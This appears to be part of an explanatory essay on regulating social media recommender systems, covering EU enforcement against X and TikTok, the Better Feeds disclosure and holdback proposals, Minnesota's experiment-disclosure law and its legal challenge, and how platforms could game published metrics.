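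Suppose a platform's assessment of civic discourse reports that it removed 2 million rule-breaking posts last year, up from 1 million, and that such posts received 0.05% of all views. Removals could have doubled because moderators worked faster or because users broke the rules twice as often. The share of views is better evidence because it measures what people saw. But expressing contempt for the other party usually doesn't break the rules, so the share could stay at 0.05% while the feed became twice as contemptuous. Neither figure comes from a comparison with a holdback group, so neither shows what the recommender system contributed.

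The information that platforms already publish has similar gaps. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines the disclosures that platforms make under Article 27. These list the signals used in ranking, but only TikTok and Snap indicate which signals count most, and both name engagement. None covers the metrics that companies use to judge their recommender systems or the teams that build them. Meta also publishes quarterly lists of the 20 most viewed posts, links, pages and domains on Facebook, but Moehring and colleagues consider these lists too sparse to be of much use.

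Regulators face the same difficulty. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes the first official overview of recurring risks under the Act, a 48-page report by the Commission and national regulators. The overview found the platforms' management of the risks generally effective, but it relied on data that the platforms had provided, so the reliability of that finding depends on which metrics they chose. Article 40 could eventually supply better evidence, because vetted researchers can request data that a company would not have volunteered, in principle including the results of a holdback.

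### The Commission's cases

By March 2025 the Commission had opened several inquiries into recommender systems but had resolved none. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches concerning misleading blue check marks, a deficient advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. It was investigating X's ranking separately, and in January 2026 it widened that investigation to cover X's move to a feed run by its Grok model.

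The Commission went further with TikTok in February 2026, when it announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breached the Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender system. A company can contest a preliminary finding before the Commission makes a final decision.

The Commission alleged that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. Frequent opening is close to what platforms count as sessions. Bing treated sessions as a sign of satisfied users, and Facebook protected them by weakening its demotion of "bad for the world" posts, but a regulator concerned with well-being can read a rise in the same number as evidence of harm. The Act doesn't settle which reading is right, but it can require a company to investigate whether the rise reflects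 harm.

### The *Better Feeds* proposals

Moehring and colleagues wrote *Better Feeds* as an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. Ovadya, Thorburn, Stray, Iyer and Jeff Allen were members, so the proposals come partly from people whose research appears throughout the earlier sections. The group wants recommender systems to serve "long-term value to users", meaning what people want on reflection rather than what they click on impulse. Each platform would decide how to measure this, using surveys, user controls or other deliberate expressions of preference.

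The group's first proposal is that platforms disclose the data and weights behind their rankings, the metrics they use for long-term value, and the metrics they use to judge product teams. The team metrics are probably the most revealing. A platform may track thousands of metrics, and a full list would not show which ones affect decisions. Employees' pay and recognition often depend on a handful of quarterly targets, so those targets are better evidence of what the company is trying to achieve.

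Weights are harder to disclose usefully because their size depends on the units. If a formula gives 6 points per predicted minute of viewing, the company could switch to seconds and report a weight of 0.1 without changing the ranking. *Better Feeds* therefore proposes that platforms multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If predicted viewing time has a standard deviation of 2 minutes, or 120 seconds, the result is 12 in either unit.

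Suppose a formula gives 1 point for a like and 20 for a reply. Across posts, the predicted probability of a like has a standard deviation of 0.10, and that of a reply has a standard deviation of 0.01. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the matching prediction gives adjusted weights of 0.10 and 0.20. Differences in predicted replies then typically affect the ranking only twice as much as differences in predicted likes, even though a reply earns 20 times as many points.

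To protect trade secrets, platforms would publish only the quartile of each weight and the overall distribution. This may hide too much. In a formula with 200 terms, the top quartile has 50, so the weight on replies could drop from the largest to the fiftieth largest without changing its published quartile. In the example of the lake photo and the jibe at a politician, such a change would decide which post came first.

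The second proposal is for holdbacks, which *Better Feeds* calls holdouts. Each year a platform would freeze the experience of a new group of users for at least 12 months, then publish how the group compared with everyone else on retention, survey answers and broader outcomes such as well-being or conflict. The platform could still give the group changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as protections against suicidal content. It would also include extra people from groups at particular risk, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users.

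This would address the bias toward short tests that misled Facebook and YouTube. It would also let companies keep individual product changes confidential, since the published result covers a year's changes together. Over a year, a large platform could survey enough people to detect the small effects that launch tests miss.

But such a holdback measures only the effect of a year's changes. If last year's feed and this year's feed both make users 2 points colder toward their opponents than they would otherwise be, the comparison shows no difference, so a platform could polarize its users for a decade and still pass every year. To detect this, the company would also need a group on a substantially different ranking, such as one from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

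The third proposal, on user choice, would require platforms to offer an easily accessible feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. A platform that didn't know what serves minors in the long run would have to give them a non-personalized feed. Moehring and colleagues expect fewer legal obstacles outside the United States, and there they would make the long-term-value feed the default for everyone. They are wary of laws that only require date-ordered alternatives, because people may try such a feed, dislike it and switch back, which lets the company claim that users prefer ranking by engagement.

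Long-term value to users is a different goal from bridging, because a person can want, after careful thought, to read nothing but attacks on the other party. *Better Feeds* deals more directly with social harm in its guidance for countries outside the United States. That guidance would have platforms measure and publish aggregate harms to at-risk populations, using measures such as polarization surveys and engagement with posts that are toxic toward opposing groups. *Better Feeds* leaves this out of its core guidance because of American free-speech law.

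### Minnesota's law on experiments

Minnesota has enacted something closer to a duty to publish A/B tests. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must describe on its website every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The description has to include the results for each version on how much people viewed or engaged with content that

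- users indicate is of high or low quality
- does or doesn't fit users' expressed preferences
- violates the platform's policies.

The platform must also explain how it assesses quality and users' preferences, and how it weights those assessments against other signals. The section took effect on 1 July 2025. Minnesota's attorney general enforces it, and users can't sue under it. In 2026 the Minnesota Legislature amended the section to require platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages, starting in July 2027, but didn't change the clause on experiments.

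Under the clause, Facebook would have had to publish how far the strong and weak demotions in its 2020 tests each reduced views of "bad for the world" posts, if that label counts as an indication of low quality. Outsiders would have learned that Facebook chose the less effective version, but not why, because the clause doesn't cover sessions. It also doesn't require the company to publish results on how users feel about each other, even if it collected them.

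The law would also produce many results of very uneven quality. With 500 people in each group, a test can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.18 standard deviations. Large platforms may run 10,000 experiments a year. Even if none of the changes had any effect, about 500 would show a "significant" difference on any one outcome. A company could bury an important finding among so many results, and a critic could pick out the worst-looking false alarm. The Office of the Minnesota Attorney General, which has to enforce the law, has observed that broad reporting requirements often have no material impact. The public would probably learn more from one well-designed annual holdback than from 10,000 short descriptions.

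NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sued to stop the law the day before it took effect. NetChoice argues that the state is compelling companies to speak, pressuring them to rank posts as it wishes, and taking their trade secrets without compensation. It also objects that the duty covers data from the whole world, and the section has no geographic limit. Paul Taske, the association's associate director of litigation, added that disclosing algorithms could help bad actors, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025). Attorney General Keith Ellison replied that companies had tested "powerful and addictive new algorithms" on Minnesotans in near secrecy.

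The objection about trade secrets has some merit, since competitors who read a description of every test would learn which features a company was considering. The claim about bad actors is weaker now that X publishes much of its ranking code, though it withholds the weights that spammers would most like to know. NetChoice (2026) also sued Minnesota over mental-health warning labels, but that suit doesn't challenge the clause on experiments.

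The free-speech claim is harder to judge. A federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring platforms to disclose their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Minnesota's requirement that platforms explain how they assess quality looks rather similar. But a court might treat a requirement to disclose experimental results differently, because those results are closer to plain facts.

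### Who should choose the goal

Disclosure doesn't settle who decides what the numbers should show. At present the company decides, and it has some claim to do so. It knows its service and can run the tests, and a neighbourhood forum needs different goals from a video app. American law also protects at least some of its decisions about what to show. But the company profits from retention and bears little of the harm from bad relations between groups. Market pressure is unlikely to correct this, because a person choosing between apps can't see how each one affects the way her opponents regard her.

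Leaving the choice to users, as *Better Feeds* largely does, avoids having a company or a government decide what is good for people. It also answers the worry about manipulation, since someone who picks a bridging feed has agreed to its aim. But most people never change the settings, so whoever sets the default decides for most users. Even a careful choice can affect relations between groups, because a user who prefers a hostile feed may write hostile replies to people who chose a calm one. In the audit of Twitter, ranking by stated preferences reduced hostility mostly by removing attacks on the reader's own side. User choice therefore works better for improving satisfaction than for bridging.

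A legislature can deal with such effects on other people, and it can bind all competitors at once. If Facebook alone accepts fewer visits in exchange for less hostility, its rivals may gain the visits. If every platform has to accept the same limit, much of that disadvantage disappears. But a government that defines good discourse would be tempted to class its critics as divisive.

An earlier Minnesota bill would have made platforms optimize for content that "a varied set of account holders" considered high quality, a goal close to diverse approval. Project DISCO, a blog run by another technology trade association, objected that the phrase was vague, that the rule would make feeds bland, and that it would hurt communities whose beliefs others regard as low quality. The blog also claimed that the rule would effectively ban personalization, which seems exaggerated because a platform could still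 personalize among the posts that qualify. The concern about unpopular minorities is more serious, and it also applies when a company adopts diverse approval voluntarily.

American courts have given legislatures limited room to regulate platforms. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent cases on Florida's and Texas's platform laws back to the lower courts, leaving open how the First Amendment applies to algorithms that respond "solely to how users act online". Later that year a federal court in California let the state restrict algorithmic feeds for minors. It distinguished parts of an algorithm that convey a point of view from functional ones, such as optimizing for time spent. In later suits against the state's attorney general, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied Meta and TikTok preliminary injunctions (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).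 But in February 2026 a court in Virginia blocked daily time limits for minors on free-speech grounds (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026).

If the California distinction holds, a law against maximizing time spent has a better chance of surviving in court than one that orders platforms to increase trust between parties. The second law would favour some messages over others because of their effect on readers, which is much closer to expressing a view. Bridging may therefore be among the hardest goals for an American legislature to impose.

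A representative panel is the remaining candidate. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest citizens' assemblies, and *Better Feeds* mentions having small groups of users deliberate at length about what a recommender system should do. A platform could draw members at random, give them several weekends with the evidence, and ask how many seconds of use it should give up for a 1% cut in hostile replies. That question can't be answered with data, and the members wouldn't have to consider advertising revenue or re-election.

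A panel has little power if the company convenes it, writes the questions and may ignore the answers. The exercise then improves the reputation of the company's existing choices and changes little else. Random selection also doesn't guarantee minorities a voice. A randomly selected panel of 50 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 4% of the population. Organizers can reserve seats, but then someone has to decide in advance which groups need them. A worldwide platform would need many panels, and they would disagree with each other.

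The decisions can be divided among several groups. A legislature could require long holdbacks and publication without specifying the desired result, and a panel could set priorities among the outcomes. The company's engineers would look for a ranking that meets those priorities, and users could opt out. This seems more defensible than letting any one of the four decide everything, though it still depends on a law that obliges the company to take the panel seriously.

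### Gaming the published numbers

Publishing a metric gives the company a reason to improve the number by the easiest route, no matter who picks the goal. For example, one of Minnesota's categories is content that violates platform policies. If such posts receive 100 of every 100,000 views and the company relaxes its rules so that 30 of those views no longer count, the published figure falls by 30% even though users see the same posts.

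Moehring and colleagues also warn that a company could judge its teams by one set of metrics and publish another. It could also neglect the software that serves the holdback, for example by not retraining its models, so that the frozen feed gets worse and the current one looks better by comparison. They recommend independent audits of both practices. An auditor can check that a company reports a metric honestly, but not that the metric measures the right thing. Under *Better Feeds*, the platform would still define its own measures of well-being and conflict.

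Surveys that don't depend on the platform are a useful check. Regulators in Britain and Australia already ask people regularly about their experiences online, and they could add questions about trust in opposing groups. Without random assignment, such surveys can't show that a ranking change caused a shift in the answers, but they could reveal that a company's users report more hostility every year while its published measures keep improving.
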